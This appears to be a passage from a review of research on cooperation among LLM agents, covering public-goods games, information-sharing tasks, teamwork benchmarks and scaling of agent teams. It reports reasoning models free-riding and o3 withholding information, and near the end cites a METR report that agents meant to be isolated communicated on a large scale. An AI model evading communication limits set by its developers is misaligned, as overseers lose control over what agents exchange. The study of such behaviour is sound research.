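The researchers used seven agents, 20 tokens and a multiplier of 1.6. Each contributed token is worth 1.6 tokens to the group but only 1.6/7, or about 0.23, to the agent that gave it. The table below shows the payoffs if every agent contributes either everything or nothing.

| Agents contributing 20 tokens | Payoff of each contributor | Payoff of each free rider | Group total |
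|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 32.0 | – | 224 |
| 6 | 27.4 | 47.4 | 212 |
| 3 | 13.7 | 33.7 | 176 |
| 0 | – | 20.0 | 140 |

An agent that stops contributing gains about 15.4 tokens and reduces the group's total by 12, whatever the others do. An agent that cares only about its own payoff and calculates correctly will therefore contribute nothing. If all seven agents do this, each ends up with 20 tokens, whereas seven agents that couldn't do the calculation and contributed out of habit would each end up with 32.

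The actual experiment lasted 15 rounds. In each round, agents also chose between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and one that didn't, and they received another 20 tokens. Each reward moved one token from the giver to the recipient, which left the group's total unchanged. Each punishment took one token from the punisher and three from the recipient, which reduced the total by four. These fixed amounts make it possible to calculate what each model would have earned from its contributions if nobody had punished anyone.

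| Model | Average contribution | Choices to give 5 tokens or fewer | Payoff without punishment | Actual payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 18.7 | 0% | 51.2 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0% | 48.9 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 48.6 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 47.5 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 46.6 | 41.5 |
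| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 45.6 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 45.5 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 43.2 | 39.8 |

The five reasoning configurations each contributed less than any of the four conventional models. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning doesn't necessarily lead to cooperation and may impair it. One of o1-mini's explanations was that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff.

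The payoffs support this conclusion less well than the contributions do. GPT-4o mini earned less than three of the reasoning configurations because its groups lost about 7.5 tokens per agent in each round to punishment. At higher reasoning effort, o3-mini contributed more but earned less, again because of punishment. However, the high-effort result and the o1-preview result each come from a single run. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, so something else in that company's training could explain the difference.

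By design, the prompts gave the agents no goal. Free riding was therefore not a mistake, and a model with the same reasoning ability could have chosen to maximise the group's return. A reasoning test measures how well a model can pursue a goal, but it doesn't show which goal the model will pursue when nobody sets one.

### When helping costs nothing

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested agents that had no conflict of interest. Ten copies of a model each held different pieces of information and needed pieces from the others to complete their tasks. An agent lost nothing by sending a piece, and every agent was instructed to maximise the group's total revenue. A simple program that always requested the pieces it needed, answered every request and submitted finished tasks completed about 204 tasks in 20 rounds.

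Across eight models, the correlation between group output and general ability, measured by Chatbot Arena ratings, was only 0.16, and the rank correlation was 0.08. A weaker model can do much better than a stronger one. OpenAI's o3-mini completed 50% as many tasks as the program, while o3, a stronger model, completed 17% as many. With only eight models, the 95% interval for the first correlation runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the study can't rule out a strong overall relation.

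To find out why groups failed, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one version, the system made all the requests and the agents mainly had to answer them. In the other, the system answered all the requests, so the agents only had to ask for the right pieces and submit their work. The table below gives the results for five of the models, as a percentage of the program's output.

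| Model | Normal game | System makes requests | System answers requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31 | 86 | 26 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |

By this measure, o3 knew how to do the work but often failed to share, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the opposite problem. Ranking all eight models by the product of the last two columns gives a rank correlation of 0.83 with the normal game. The two tests of behaviour in the group predicted its output much better than general ability did, although the tests and the output were all measured in the same game.

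Groups of o3-mini agents did far worse when the system made requests for them, which is odd because o3-mini had answered about 95% of requests in the normal game. The large number of automatic requests may have changed how it behaved. If so, the middle column doesn't measure a fixed willingness to share.

The causes call for different remedies. Explicit instructions on when to ask, send and submit roughly doubled the output of models that were bad at the work, and a small bonus for sharing helped models that withheld information. Both changes raised the group's output without changing the model.

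### Evidence that stronger models make better teammates

*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) found a much closer link between individual ability and collective behaviour. The researchers placed 18 newer models in small teams for 240 tasks covering eight aspects of teamwork, such as asking for missing information and helping without being asked. In each task, a scripted teammate created a problem. The researchers scored a model only on tasks it could solve alone, so a low score should reflect poor teamwork rather than an inability to do the task.

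Across the 17 models with a published score on a general capability index, the correlation between capability and teamwork was 0.92, which is strong evidence that the two are related. But these models' capability scores ranged widely, from 12 to 58. Among the six most capable, the correlation calculated from the published figures was −0.52, with an interval wide enough to include a moderate positive correlation. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 differed by less than one point in capability but by 11 in teamwork. The index is therefore useful for telling weak teammates from strong ones, but is little help in choosing between leading models.

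More capable models did worse on only one aspect, handling conflict (a correlation of −0.34, with an interval that includes zero). When a teammate pushed for its own way of dividing resources and threatened to leave, the more capable models tended to give in. Giving in did the teams little harm. Across all models, the deals reached in these tasks were worth 94% of the best possible total on average.

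Wu and colleagues measured one model's contribution while keeping its partners the same, so their results don't show what a whole group of such models would achieve. *MultiAgentBench* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2025) measured group results, using intermediate milestones to score both task completion and the quality of collaboration. The survey *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that GPT-4o mini had the highest average task score, ahead of GPT-3.5 and Llama models. That ranking is unsurprising, but it covers too few models to show how closely group results follow individual ability.

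Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran a larger comparison of nine models on six agent benchmarks. They tested each model as a single agent and in four kinds of team: agents working independently, agents under an orchestrator that assigns and checks work, agents that discuss the task as equals, and a mixture of the last two. Teams and single agents had similar computing budgets. Average scores rose with the models' general capability, both for single agents and for all four kinds of team.

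Whether a team did better than one agent depended heavily on the task. In financial analysis, single agents averaged 35% and teams with an orchestrator averaged 63%. In PlanCraft, where agents make objects in the game Minecraft, single agents averaged 57% and the same kind of team averaged 28%. Research on a company divides into parts that agents can do at the same time, but crafting an object takes a few steps in a fixed order, and the team spent much of its budget on messages about those steps.

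Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to lower the score once a single agent scored above about 45%. Stronger models can therefore form better teams and still gain less from teamwork. The threshold did not always hold. On a set of office tasks, single agents averaged 63%, and teams that discussed the work still scored about 6% higher.

Their regression predicted scores from capability, task features and measures of coordination, and explained about 37% of the variance in held-out results. It was better at choosing among the five arrangements, picking the best one in 87% of held-out cases, compared with 20% for a random choice. A developer could use it to decide how to organise a team, but not to forecast the team's score with much precision.

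### Partners, messages and repetition

Testing a model alone leaves out most of what varies between groups. Eighteen models can form 1,140 teams of three if a team can include several copies of one model, and the four communication structures in MultiAgentBench raise the number of combinations to 4,560. Eighteen individual scores could predict how all of these combinations perform only if partners and communication structure affected every model in much the same way.

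Changing only a model's teammate can greatly affect its performance. In Wu and colleagues' conflict tasks, the leading models always found the best way to divide the resources when they worked alone and knew what both sides needed. The same models, dividing the same resources, found it in 84% of runs with an ordinary teammate and in only 14% with one that applied pressure.

The effect of communication also varies between models. *MECoBench* (2026) tested pairs of agents in simulated physical environments, with and without messages. The table below gives their success rates on tasks that they had to do in sequence.

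| Model | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 18% | 82% |
| Qwen3-VL, 32 billion | 7% | 37% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 6% | 62% |

The two Qwen models scored almost the same without messages, but the smaller one scored 25 points higher than the larger one with messages. Developers also can't always assume that their communication rules will hold. METR reported in August 2026 that agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated on a large scale.

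The effect of adding agents varies. In MECoBench, teams of a small Qwen model did best with three agents and worse with more. Three of them performed almost as well as one agent four times the size, but the individual model's limits still restricted the team. In hide-and-seek, teams of three locked only 36% more boxes than a single hider, although they may have been running out of boxes to lock. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that agents building applications each used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight. This measures token use, so it doesn't show that eight agents produce the best software.

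Repetition can change an agent's best choice. In a single round of the public-goods game, a free rider gains 15.4 tokens, but it loses 18 if each of the other six agents spends one token on punishing it. An agent that considers only the current round should neither contribute nor punish. If the free rider contributes its 20 tokens after being punished, however, each of the others gains about 4.6 tokens in every later round, so an agent that looks further ahead may do both. The models' behaviour in the first round was also a poor guide to their behaviour in the last, as contributions by o1-mini eventually fell to zero and those by o1-preview swung up and down.

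A group's performance depends on how it is organised as well as on which model it uses. *Organizational Principles Enable Collective Intelligence in Embodied AI* (2026) compared eight language models on 25 simulated firefighting tasks. The choice of model had a significant effect on group performance, but performance did not rise steadily with model size. A better team structure improved results by broadly similar proportions across the models. If that holds elsewhere, developers could measure a structure's benefit with one model and use the result to forecast its benefit with another.

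Researchers could test models in small, inexpensive groups before building a large one. In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026), behaviour in short cooperation games predicted how well teams carried out scientific work. Models that took more from a shared resource in one game later produced worse scientific output. The ability to follow instructions, which researchers can test in a single model, also predicted better results. Theory-of-mind ability did not bring the benefit that earlier studies had found in guessing games, perhaps because the scientific work was much more complex.
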